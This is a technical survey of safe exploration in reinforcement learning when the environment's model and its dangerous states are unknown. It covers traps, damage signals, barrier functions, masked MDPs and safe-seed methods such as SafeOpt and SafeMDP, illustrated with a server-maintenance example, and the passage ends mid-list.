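# Safe learning without a model when the dangerous states are unknown in advance

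## What is the problem, and what does the learner not know?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by acting and observing what follows. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models. Learning by trial and error can involve mistakes that cannot be undone, such as crashing a robot helicopter beyond repair in its first minute of practice. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn without making such mistakes. The problem is hardest when the agent starts with neither a model of how its environment works nor a list of situations to avoid.

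### Basic terms

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward r(s, a) scores each step between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

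A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each state it gives an action, or odds over several actions. The agent looks for a policy that earns a high total reward in the long run, and because it does not know the transition odds it has to learn from experience. Regret measures how well it does so over T steps:

Regret(T) = expected total reward of a reference policy − expected total reward of the agent

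Regret is usually measured against the best possible policy. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) instead measure it against a mentor, a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask what to do in its current state. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. For instance, a regret of 100 after 10,000 steps is an average loss of 0.01 per step. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average loss does not shrink towards zero, and theorists do not count the agent as having learned.

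### An example with two storage volumes

A maintenance agent runs on a server whose disk is nearly full. It can delete storage volume A, delete storage volume B, or leave both alone. One volume holds temporary files that nobody needs, and the other holds the only copy of the company's customer data. The agent cannot tell which is which from their identifiers, and it cannot read their contents because both volumes are encrypted. This example is invented, but software agents have deleted live databases.

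Suppose each day earns a reward of 1 if the customer data is intact and the disk has free space, 0.9 if the data is intact but the disk is full, and 0 if the data is gone.

| Decision on the first day | Daily reward if A holds the temporary files | Daily reward if B holds the temporary files |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | 1 | 0 |
| Delete B | 0 | 1 |
| Delete neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Over 1,000 days, the best policy collects a reward of 1,000. Never deleting either volume collects 900, a regret of 100. Deleting the wrong volume collects nothing, a regret of 1,000, and choosing which volume to delete by coin toss has an expected regret of 500. These figures grow in proportion to the number of days.

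The same numbers show why regret is an imperfect measure of safety. An agent that is 95 per cent sure that A holds the temporary files expects 0.95 a day from deleting A and 0.9 from waiting. If it maximises expected reward, it deletes A and takes a one-in-twenty chance of destroying the customer data. The company may well consider that risk too high. It could attach a large penalty to the loss, but it would have to think of the loss beforehand and put a figure on it.

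### Dangerous states and traps

A dangerous state is one that the people responsible want the agent never to enter, whether or not anyone has listed it. A trap is a state after which no later behaviour can recover what was lost. Whether a state is a trap depends on the environment and its rewards, not on people's judgement. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) formally defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next.

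Losing the customer data is both dangerous and irreversible. Detaching the customer volume for an hour is dangerous because customers see errors, but reattaching it restores the service. Plaut and colleagues give the example of serious but not fatal food poisoning, which may make a person more careful afterwards. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) allows for survivable harm in one version of its problem, where any policy is acceptable if it never collects more than a fixed number of units of damage.

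A trap need not be dangerous either. If the agent converts the disk to a format that permanently lowers the daily reward by one per cent, regret grows by 0.01 a day without end. This is a trap by Kosoy's definition, though the company might not care. Irreversibility alone does not make an action a trap. Deleting the temporary files cannot be undone, but it is not a trap because nothing of value is lost.

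Some papers define traps without reference to regret. *TW-CRL* (2025), which concerns tasks with a goal to reach, defines a trap state as a non-goal state from which every action leads to another trap state. An agent may still move freely among trap states, but it can never leave them.

Even a complete list of dangerous states may not be enough to determine which behaviour is safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a small MDP in which two policies share a state and an action. One policy is safe at a level of 0.8, meaning that the agent can still return to its starting point with a probability of at least 0.8. The other repeats a different action and is certain to end in a state it cannot leave. Safety also depends on how often the agent visits a state, so Moldovan and Abbeel define it for whole policies.

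### Two meanings of "model-free"

In this field, a model is a description of the transition probabilities and rewards. Authors use "model-free" in two ways. Some mean that the agent is not given a model. In this sense, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes model-based methods, which start from an approximately accurate model, from model-free methods, which have to use data that the agent generates by acting.

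Others use "model-free" to describe an algorithm that never builds a model of its own. Chen and colleagues follow a convention of calling an algorithm model-free if it needs much less storage than a full model would. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents Quasar, an algorithm for reaching a target state that is model-free in this sense. Quasar learns a value for each pair of state and action and never estimates the probabilities of moving between states. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, it stores on the order of ten thousand numbers, while a table of transition probabilities would need ten million.

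"Model-free" here means that nobody has supplied the transition odds, whether or not the agent estimates them from experience. This meaning matters for safety during learning because even an agent that estimates the odds starts without knowing them, and it has no data on an action it has never taken. For example, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* calls its algorithm model-based because the algorithm weighs a set of hypotheses about the environment, but it is not given the true one.

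In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) define a model as reversible access to the environment. The agent can try an action, look at the result, return to the same state and try another. Without a model, the agent has to continue from wherever its action has taken it. Given an accurate model of the server, the maintenance agent could delete A inside the model, see the customer data disappear, and then delete B instead on the real machine.

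### Whether mistakes can be undone

How much the lack of a model costs depends on whether the environment itself offers a way back. In a communicating MDP, some policy leads from any state to any other. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) uses this property to formalise the assumption that an agent can always recover from a wrong action, and measures the difficulty of recovery by the diameter:

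D = max over pairs (s, s′) of the smallest expected number of steps from s to s′

If D is 50, the agent can get back to where it was in 50 steps on average, even after the worst single move. Since each step gives a reward of at most 1, the agent loses at most about 50 units of reward by making that move.

A multichain MDP can lack this guarantee. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, describe environments divided into regions that the agent cannot re-enter after leaving, or cannot leave after entering. For example, a robot may descend a slope too steep to climb back up. They argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions has this structure. In such environments, the gain, which is the best long-run average reward per step that the agent can still achieve from a given state, can differ between states. In a communicating MDP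 the gain is the same everywhere, so there are no traps in Kosoy's sense. In the server example, the gain is 1 while the customer data exists and 0 once the data is gone.

Papers use these terms differently. A weakly communicating MDP is a communicating MDP plus some states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy, such as a start-up phase. Apart from being unable to return to those states, the agent can still recover from mistakes. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) counts every weakly communicating MDP as multichain, so its use of the term includes MDPs where mistakes are recoverable. For safety, the narrower sense of "multichain" is the useful one, in which some states cannot be reached from others and a choice can be irreversible. Moldovan and Abbeel use "ergodic" for roughly what others call "communicating".

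Yu and Heidt call their method "essentially model-free", although it requires the transition graph, which records the states that each action can lead to but not their probabilities. This is a large requirement for safety, because the graph already shows which moves cannot be undone, though it is a modest one if the aim is only to reduce statistical estimation.

### Safety while learning, and learning without resets

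An agent may enter many dangerous states during training even if its final policy avoids them all. Much of the theory concerns only the final policy. Chen and colleagues mainly study sample complexity, the smallest number of samples needed to make the learned policy nearly as good as the target with high probability. Sample complexity does not measure the damage the agent does while collecting those samples. Safety during learning is stricter because it requires the agent to avoid dangerous states on every step, including the first. Plaut and colleagues adopt a similar requirement, arguing that a good policy is futile if the agent causes irreparable damage before finding it.

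Training with resets makes the difference easy to overlook. In episodic learning, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, the environment returns to a starting state, and the agent tries again, so a trap spoils only one attempt. Some definitions of episodic regret don't require a physical reset but take the damage from earlier episodes as given, so a trap still counts against only the episode in which the agent enters it. Kosoy observes that algorithms with guarantees of this kind for sufficiently general classes of environment eventually enter every trap they encounter.

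An agent on a live system learns in one continuous run, without resets. Besides undoing damage, resets seem to help the agent explore. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that a widely used algorithm learned much more slowly or failed altogether when resets were removed from a simulated reaching task, probably because it explored too few states. Irrevocable choices limit experience further, since a single run through a multichain MDP may not visit all the parts that matter. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that must use earlier experience to complete an unfamiliar task in a single trial, without human intervention. Algorithms designed for episodes often failed to recover after straying into unfamiliar states.

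### Four degrees of ignorance

An agent without a model may still have other knowledge, and which guarantees are possible depends on that knowledge.

In the mildest case, the learner has a list of the dangerous states and lacks only the odds of reaching them. The company has told the maintenance agent that the customer data must never disappear, but the agent does not know which deletion would make it disappear. A shield, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces those it judges too risky, can combine such a list with partial knowledge of the environment. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) represents partial knowledge as the set of states that might follow each action, without their odds. An action is safe if every state in its set is safe. On the server, deleting volume A and deleting volume B have the same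 set, "temporary files gone" or "customer data gone", so the shield would block both. One more fact, such as a log entry showing that a customer wrote to volume B this morning, would remove "customer data gone" from the set for volume A and allow the agent to delete that volume.

Even without a list of dangerous states, the environment may still signal each entry into one. Castellano and colleagues model this as a damage signal that equals 1 when a step does harm and 0 otherwise. On the server, an alarm that sounds when customer data disappears is accurate, but it comes too late to save that data. It would be more useful to a company with a hundred identically arranged servers, where the agent could learn from one loss to avoid the same mistake on the other ninety-nine. Castellano and colleagues accept that unsafe events during training are unavoidable in their setting, and try to limit exposure,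 the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not harm follows. The signal can also lag behind the decision. If the agent spends the afternoon scheduling a deletion for midnight and nobody can cancel it, the action is already unsafe in the afternoon, but the alarm won't sound until the data is deleted.

Sometimes the agent gets no usable signal, but a mentor knows what to do. In the setting of Plaut and colleagues, the agent never observes rewards and learns only from the actions that the mentor demonstrates when asked. They chose this setting because nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one happened. The maintenance agent can ask the storage administrator, and one answer tells it what to do on this server. Whether the answer helps on the next server depends on local generalisation, the assumption that advice given in one state is nearly as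 good in a similar state. Volumes whose identifiers differ by a single digit may have nothing in common, so the agent needs a better measure of similarity than the names.

Finally, there may be nobody who knows what either volume holds, because the administrator has left the company and there is no record. No algorithm can then guarantee the right deletion, but the agent may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor that can either abstain, for a reward of exactly 0, or commit to an action whose reward is at most 1 and has no lower limit. Leaving both volumes alone is a form of abstaining, and it is safe only because the server in the example can run on a full disk. If a full disk would corrupt the customer data overnight, the agent would have no option that it knew to be safe.

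## If mistakes can be survived, how many are needed to learn what to avoid?

No algorithm can guarantee that an agent will avoid a danger it knows nothing about, because a safe environment and a dangerous one may look the same until the agent takes the harmful action. But an agent that survives its mistakes can learn from them. Castellano and colleagues showed that if a damage signal reports every harm, the agent can find all the unsafe actions after a finite expected number of mistakes, even if it knows no safe action at the start.

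### Removing an action after its first harm

The simplest setting is a multi-armed bandit, where the agent chooses among the same K actions in every round and its choices do not affect later rounds. Each action causes harm with its own probability p, which the agent does not know. In the strictest version, an action counts as safe only if p is zero.

The agent begins with all K actions on a list of candidates. In each round it picks one from the list, and if the damage signal reports harm, it removes that action permanently. It never removes a safe action, since a safe action never causes harm. An unsafe action takes 1/p tries on average to cause its first harm, which gives a bound on exposure:

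Expected exposure ≤ sum of 1/p over all unsafe actions

This holds however long the agent runs and however it chooses among the candidates.

Suppose the maintenance agent has ten clean-up scripts. Eight are harmless, and the other two each crash the database on 10 per cent of their runs. The database restarts within a minute and loses nothing. The agent's expected exposure is at most 1/0.1 + 1/0.1 = 20 runs of an unsafe script. Only two of those runs end in a crash, because the agent drops each script after its first crash. If the two unsafe scripts each crashed the database on 1 per cent of their runs, the bound would rise to 200 runs, but there would still be only two crashes.

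How long the search takes depends on how the agent chooses. If it picks uniformly at random from the scripts still on its list, the search has two stages:

| Unsafe scripts left | Chance of a crash per round | Expected rounds | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 2/10 × 0.1 = 2% | 50 | 10 |
| 1 of 9 | 1/9 × 0.1 = 1.1% | 90 | 10 |
| Both stages | | 140 | 20 |

More generally, if M of the K actions are unsafe and each causes harm with a probability of at least p:

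Expected rounds ≤ (1/p) × [K/M + (K − 1)/(M − 1) + … + (K − M + 1)/1]

Castellano and colleagues simplify this sum to a logarithmic formula, which gives about 108 rounds for the ten scripts. This is too low because the last step of their proof assumes that 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M is less than log(M + 1), when it is greater (for M = 2, the sum is 1.5 and the logarithm is 1.10). This error does not affect the exposure bound, and the expected time is still finite.

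The agent cannot tell when it has finished, though, because it does not know how many scripts are unsafe. If it knew that every unsafe script crashes the database at least 10 per cent of the time, it could become fairly confident in a script after 44 clean runs, since an unsafe script would have less than a 1 per cent chance of running 44 times without a crash. Without a known lower limit on p, no number of clean runs gives the same assurance.

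Finding the best action is harder than finding the unsafe ones. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), an earlier version of this work, points out that an agent looking for the highest average reward must keep returning to inferior actions, and that the number of these tries grows without limit. A run of poor results may only be bad luck. But a single harm proves that an action is not perfectly safe, so the agent never needs to try it again.

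### If the first harm is fatal

Now suppose that a crash destroys the only copy of the customer data. While the agent picks uniformly among the ten scripts, each round still has a 2 per cent chance of a crash, so the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. Even if the agent does, it has removed nothing from its list, because it has seen no crash, and the risk in round 101 is still 2 per cent. The elimination algorithm learns only from crashes, so its guarantee holds only if the agent survives them.

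In this situation the agent would do better to explore less. If it picked one script at random and never ran another, it would have an 80 per cent chance of keeping the data forever. But it might settle on a script that frees hardly any disk space.

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study an intermediate case, in which the agent can absorb limited losses. It starts with a budget, each round adds a reward between −1 and 1, and the process stops if the budget runs out. Suppose every reward is either 1 or −1, and even the best action loses 10 per cent of the time. With a budget of 3, any agent has at least a one in a thousand chance (0.1³) of losing the first three rounds and having to stop. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can make regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds in this problem. They also conclude that a successful agent has to favour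 promising actions from the first rounds, when an ordinary bandit algorithm would still be experimenting.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut note a similar dependence in methods that guarantee no violations by falling back on a known safe action. These methods generally assume that the violation in any one step is bounded.

### Passing blame back to earlier actions

In an MDP, an action can be unsafe without causing immediate harm, because it may lead to a state from which harm is unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues track this with a barrier function B(s, a), which is 0 if, after taking action a in state s, the agent has some way of continuing that never causes damage, and minus infinity if damage remains possible whatever the agent does next. No reward can make up for minus infinity, so an agent that respects the barrier would not accept a known one-in-twenty chance of destroying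 the customer data in return for free disk space.

The agent begins with B = 0 everywhere, treating every action as safe. After each step from s to s′, it updates the value:

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)

D is 1 if the step caused damage and 0 otherwise. Since log(0) is minus infinity and log(1) is 0, the agent permanently marks a pair of state and action as unsafe if either the step itself caused damage or it led to a state where the agent has already marked every available action.

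Suppose the agent schedules a deletion that nobody can cancel. The job is queued and then locked, and in both states the agent can only wait. The job then destroys a test database, which engineers restore from a backup before the next run.

- On the first run, the agent marks waiting in the locked state, because damage followed directly.
- On the second run, it marks waiting in the queued state, because that led to the locked state.
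- On the third run, it marks scheduling the deletion. By then the job is already in the queue, so the database is lost again.

The agent therefore needs three losses to learn about one bad decision, and each further stage of delay would add another. If the queued and locked states offered several useless actions, the agent would also have to mark every action in a state before it could treat that state as hopeless. The method in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) avoids much of this repetition. Its agent stores the transitions it has seen and, before every episode, works backwards from the states it believes to be unsafe. After the first run, this agent could trace the loss back to the scheduling decision if the damage signal were clear.

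The barrier calculation comes from *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), where the first damage ends the run. In that setting, the probability of ever causing damage equals the probability of causing it on the next step plus the average probability of causing it from the state that follows. The barrier records only whether this total is zero. Its starting value matters because a function that marks everything as unsafe also satisfies the equation for B. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) finds that a related equation for deterministic systems has a spurious solution, as well as solutions that correctly describe regions where the agent can stay safe.

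The same reasoning has been useful in medicine, where a patient can be beyond rescue some time before death. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) treats such conditions as dead-end states and suggests that the states just before them may be the most important to flag, since they may offer the last chance to act.

Castellano and colleagues also bound the time needed to find every unsafe pair. If the harmonic sum from their appendix replaces the faulty logarithm, the bound becomes:

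Expected samples ≤ (L + 1) × (N/ρ) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

N is the number of state-action pairs, and ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. L is the lag, the largest number of steps that can pass before damage shows that an action was unsafe. For 40 pairs and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 3,400 samples with a lag of 1 and about 6,800 with a lag of 3. The expected exposure has the same bound, because the agent's unsafe actions cannot outnumber its total actions. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that these upper bounds are loose.

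The theorem also assumes that the agent can sample any state-action pair at any time, which would mean being able to put the server into any condition and try any command. Under Moerland and colleagues' definition, such reversible access counts as having a model.

In their experiment, Castellano and colleagues used ordinary episodes instead. They simulated a robot in a square room with an obstacle in the middle, where any collision counted as damage, and divided its positions, headings and steering commands into 28,224 state-action pairs. The robot learned the barrier over two million episodes, each of which began in a random state and ended after a collision or 100 steps. They then gave it a goal to reach and compared it with an ordinary learner. After 20,000 episodes of training on this task, the robot with the barrier reached the goal in all 100 test runs, and the ordinary learner in 49.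 Knowing the barrier helped, but the comparison leaves out the collisions the robot had while learning it.

### Allowing some harm

The barrier treats a one-in-a-million chance of damage the same as near certainty. On a real server, almost any command has some chance of causing a fault, so an agent that accepts no risk would eventually discard almost every command. Castellano and colleagues therefore also consider a relaxed version of the bandit problem, in which an action is acceptable if it causes harm no more often than a chosen limit, so a single harm no longer rules it out.

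Suppose the limit is 10 per cent, and the company wants to keep nearly all the scripts that crash the database at most 5 per cent of the time. The agent starts each script's score at zero. Each crash adds log(0.10/0.05), or 0.69, and each clean run subtracts log(0.95/0.90), or 0.054. The agent discards a script when its score reaches log(1/α), where α is the accepted chance of wrongly discarding a good script. For α = 5 per cent the threshold is 3.0, so the agent discards a script if its first five runs all crash. About 13 clean runs cancel out one crash.

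A script that crashes the database just over 10 per cent of the time gains about 0.02 points per run on average, so it takes an average of about 145 runs and 15 crashes to reach the threshold. Under the strict rule, the agent would have dropped it after one crash, which takes ten runs on average. Accepting a 20 per cent chance of discarding a good script would roughly halve the number of runs. Castellano and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with 1,000 actions, where settings that reduced exposure also discarded more safe actions. The test doesn't guarantee that scripts with a crash rate between 5 and 10 per cent will be either kept or dropped.

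Distinguishing safe from unsafe states is also slow if the agent gets noisy readings of danger instead of a yes-or-no signal. In the setting of Xiong and colleagues, each state has a hidden danger level, and any excess over a threshold counts as a violation. If an unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a small amount g, the agent needs on the order of 1/g² readings to recognise it. Each visit adds g to the total violation, so that state contributes on the order of 1/g. If every unsafe state is well above the threshold, the total violation stays bounded however long the agent runs, apart from logarithmic factors. If some are arbitrarily close to it, the total can grow like √(ST), where S is the number of states and T the number of steps. Xiong and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, also find that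 violations in their setting must grow at least with the square root of the number of steps.

Another way to allow some harm is to limit the total. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, give the agent a damage budget for each run and work out the smallest remaining budget that makes each action acceptable:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage on the step + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

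Damage on the step is 1 if moving to s′ may cause damage and 0 if it cannot. Suppose a reboot causes one short outage and may leave the server in a state where even the best repair causes another. The reboot then needs a budget of 2. An agent allowed two outages during a maintenance window can reboot at the start, but not after it has caused one. The agent must track the damage it has done, because the same action in the same state can be acceptable early in the run and unacceptable later.

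### Learning about actions without trying them

In all these methods, the number of mistakes grows with the number of unsafe actions. If the maintenance agent had a thousand unsafe scripts and treated each one separately, it would cause a thousand crashes before eliminating them all. It could cause fewer if it could use what it learned about one script to judge others.

Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (October 2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, measure how much this helps. In a masked MDP, some actions are invalid, and the agent does not know which. It does know d numerical features of every action in every state. A hidden rule multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, and the action is valid if this score is positive. The agent observes the exact score of each action it tries. An invalid action ends the useful part of the episode, and the next episode starts afresh.

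For example, suppose the score for deleting a storage volume is a constant plus a multiple of the number of times anyone wrote to it last week. The agent deletes a volume with no writes and observes a score of 0.3, then deletes one with a single write and observes 0.1. The score falls by 0.2 per write, so deleting a volume with two writes must score −0.1. The agent has learned, without making a mistake, that this deletion is invalid.

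In general, an agent that avoids every action it could have known to be invalid makes at most d mistakes. Each mistake reveals the score in a direction that its earlier tries had not covered, and there are only d independent directions. With 1,000 scripts described by five features, the limit is five mistakes. But the agent may still have to make some, because an action with an unfamiliar feature can be invalid in a way that nothing in its experience reveals. Reboul and colleagues prove that there are masked MDPs in which every algorithm has, for some hidden rule:

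Expected regret ≥ (H/4) × min(T, d − 1)

H is the number of steps in an episode, T is the number of episodes and d is the number of independent features. The lower bound is on regret, or lost reward, and an invalid action on the first step loses the episode's entire reward of H. Reboul and colleagues prove the bound for d ≥ 3, using a starting state with d − 1 actions, only one of which is valid. Each action has its own feature, so a failed try rules out that action but gives no information about which of the others is valid. With ten actions, the agent fails 4.5 times on average before it finds the valid one, losing 4.5H. The general formula gives a weaker bound of 2.5H for this case. Their algorithm's regret never exceeds H × min(T, d), so the upper and lower bounds differ only by a modest constant factor.

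These results rely on exact scores. If the agent in the example had learned only that the first two deletions were valid, it could not have ruled out the third. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of yes-or-no feedback, where the learner finds out whether an item is good only by accepting it. Wrongly rejecting a good item also counts as a mistake. Even if one of the rules the learner is choosing between is exactly right, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds may stay constant, grow like √T or grow in proportion to T, depending on the set of rules. Generalising therefore helps only if that set is suitably simple.

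The masked MDP results also depend on the agent getting a fresh start after each mistake. Reboul and colleagues use this in a method that plans when to try uncertain actions. In one of their examples, the agent can follow a route it knows to be valid, collect most of the episode's reward, and test an unfamiliar action on the last step, when a mistake would forfeit little reward. A live system may have no such moment, because deleting the only copy of the customer data does as much damage at the end of the day as at the beginning.

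## What does a known safe starting point make possible?

An agent that cannot survive its first mistake has to know something about safety before it starts. This knowledge can come from a safe seed, a set of states or a policy known to be safe before learning begins. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) point out in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that an agent without a seed may fail on its first step. To explore beyond the seed safely, the agent must also assume some regularity, usually that similar states are about equally safe. If danger could appear anywhere without warning, the agent could learn about an action only by trying it.

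### Growing a safe region

Suppose the maintenance agent adjusts the size of the database's cache. Customers' requests fail if the response time exceeds a limit, so the safety margin is the time left before that limit. At the current cache size of 1 gigabyte (GB), the agent measures a margin of 0.6 seconds. Engineers have told it that the margin never changes by more than 2 seconds per GB. Mathematicians call this bound a Lipschitz constant.

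Safe distance = margin ÷ maximum slope = 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.3 GB

Every size from 0.7 to 1.3 GB must therefore be safe, although the agent has tried only one of them. It can now move to the edge of this region, measure again and extend it:

| Cache size | Measured margin | Safe distance | Region now extends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GB | 0.6 s | 0.3 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 1.3 GB | 0.5 s | 0.25 GB | 1.55 GB |
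| 1.55 GB | 0.25 s | 0.125 GB | 1.675 GB |
| 1.675 GB | 0.125 s | 0.0625 GB | 1.7375 GB |

In this example the margin reaches zero at 1.8 GB. Each of the last measurements halves the remaining distance, so the agent keeps getting closer to that limit without crossing it.

Now suppose that sizes between 1.8 and 2.2 GB make requests fail, while larger ones are safe and would make the database much faster. The agent never discovers this, because a measurement certifies every size within a certain distance. A measurement below the gap that certified 2.3 GB would also certify 2.0 GB, which is unsafe. To use the larger sizes, the agent would need a second seed above the gap, for instance from an engineer who has already run the database at 3 GB.

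If the slope limit is too low, the certificates don't guarantee safety. For example, if the margin can actually change by 4 seconds per GB, it could fall from 0.6 to −0.6 between 1.0 and 1.3 GB, and requests would fail at the agent's first move. Setting the limit too high is safe but can stop the search. With a limit of 6, the safe distance shrinks to 0.1 GB, and if the cache size can change only in steps of 0.25 GB, the agent cannot certify any new size.

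### Replacing the slope with confidence bounds

A single slope limit has to cover the steepest change anywhere, even if the margin varies gently almost everywhere else. Many methods instead use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untried setting a predicted margin and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. How quickly it grows depends on the kernel, a function chosen by the engineers to describe how closely the margins at two settings are related. The agent treats a setting as safe if:

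predicted margin − b × standard deviation ≥ 0

The multiplier b controls how cautious the agent is. With b = 2, a setting with a predicted margin of 0.5 passes if the standard deviation is 0.2 but fails if it is 0.3. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied such a rule to the controller of a four-rotor drone. It adapted SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm for trying out settings safely, so that it no longer needed a slope limit.

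The rule still depends on an assumption about smoothness. The guarantee holds only if b is large enough to keep the true margin above the lower bound at every setting and time. The right value of b depends on a norm that measures how sharply the true function varies relative to the kernel. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that overestimating this norm makes the agent too cautious, and underestimating it may let the agent try something unsafe.

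In practice, engineers seldom use a valid multiplier. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of set the multiplier by a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that the usual choice is a constant such as 2. Their simulations produced significant safety violations when the assumed limit on the norm was too low, and they conclude that engineers cannot reliably derive this limit from what they normally know about a system.

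*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the function's norm from data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Such a method still needs some assumption about the function, because measurements inside the safe region alone cannot rule out a sudden drop just outside it.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to return to a known slope limit. Their algorithm, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to choose which setting to try next. It uses the slope limit and a limit on measurement error to determine which settings are safe. If each reading in the cache example could be wrong by up to 0.1 seconds, a measured margin of 0.6 seconds would guarantee a true margin of only 0.5 seconds, and the safe distance would be 0.25 GB. The researchers suggest deriving the slope limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.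 This seems harder for a database than for a motor, since response times can change abruptly when a program runs out of memory.

### Being able to return

The maintenance agent can set the cache back to its old size at any time, but a robot may not be able to go back the way it came, so it can get stuck in a place that is not itself dangerous. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extended SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. Before the agent enters a new state, it checks that the state is safe with high probability and that it can get there and back through safe states. They prove that, with high probability, the agent explores the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state.

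The agent can't check for a way back unless it knows where each action leads. SafeMDP receives this information in advance, and only the safety of the states is unknown. In the mildest case described earlier, the agent instead knows which states are dangerous but not the transition odds.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation based on a height map of Mars. A rover started on fairly flat ground near a hill too steep to climb and a crater it could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach. Without the requirement that it be able to return, the rover soon had no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only whether the rover could return, ignoring slope, attempted an unsafe move at the crater's edge. The experiment does not test the formal guarantee, because it used a fixed multiplier instead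 of the proof's much more cautious one.

SafeMDP tries to map the whole safe region, including parts irrelevant to the agent's task. The 2019 paper by Turchetta and colleagues introduces GoOSE, which explores only as needed. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and GoOSE allows it if the action is already known to be safe. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements at safe points until it can certify the action as safe or rule it out. In the cache example, GoOSE would not measure sizes below 0.7 GB if the learning algorithm never proposed one.

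Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with averages of nearby measurements and a known slope limit. On another simulated Martian landscape, their method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe state, while a Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and entered one. Their method was clearly faster, but a single violation is little evidence of which method is safer. Murali and colleagues also reused the slope limit from an artificial test grid instead of deriving one for the terrain.

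A rover's seed might come from mission planners who choose a flat landing site. Both SafeMDP and the method of Murali and colleagues set the lower bound on each seed state's safety at the required threshold and never reduce it, whatever the agent later measures. If the planners are wrong, the rover is in danger from the start, and the certificates for neighbouring states may be wrong too.

### Keeping a set chance of returning

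Moldovan and Abbeel do not assume that the agent knows where its actions lead. Their agent starts with a belief, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible. They imagine that someone may recall the agent at a random moment. An exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy with:

probability of getting home after the recall ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. If δ is 0.98, the agent may accept up to a 2 per cent chance of being unable to return.

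The same return policy must work in every environment the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent can stop a service and knows that one of two commands will restart it and the other will erase its data. A way back certainly exists, but if the agent has no idea which command is right, its chance of getting back is only 50 per cent.

Calculating this chance exactly can be very hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that solving it would also solve 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "x or y or not z", and it is true when every clause has at least one true alternative. They construct a way home with one stage for each clause. Each stage has three states, one for each alternative, and the agent can pass through a state only if its alternative is true. The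 agent considers every combination of true and false values equally likely.

It then has some chance of returning exactly when at least one combination makes the formula true. A fast general method for deciding whether the agent has any chance of returning would therefore also solve 3SAT. No known method solves 3SAT in time polynomial in the size of the formula, and none exists unless P = NP.

Moldovan and Abbeel instead calculate a lower bound on the chance of returning. They replace all the possible environments with their average and subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. The calculation has two steps:

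1. Find the return policy with the best lower bound from each state.
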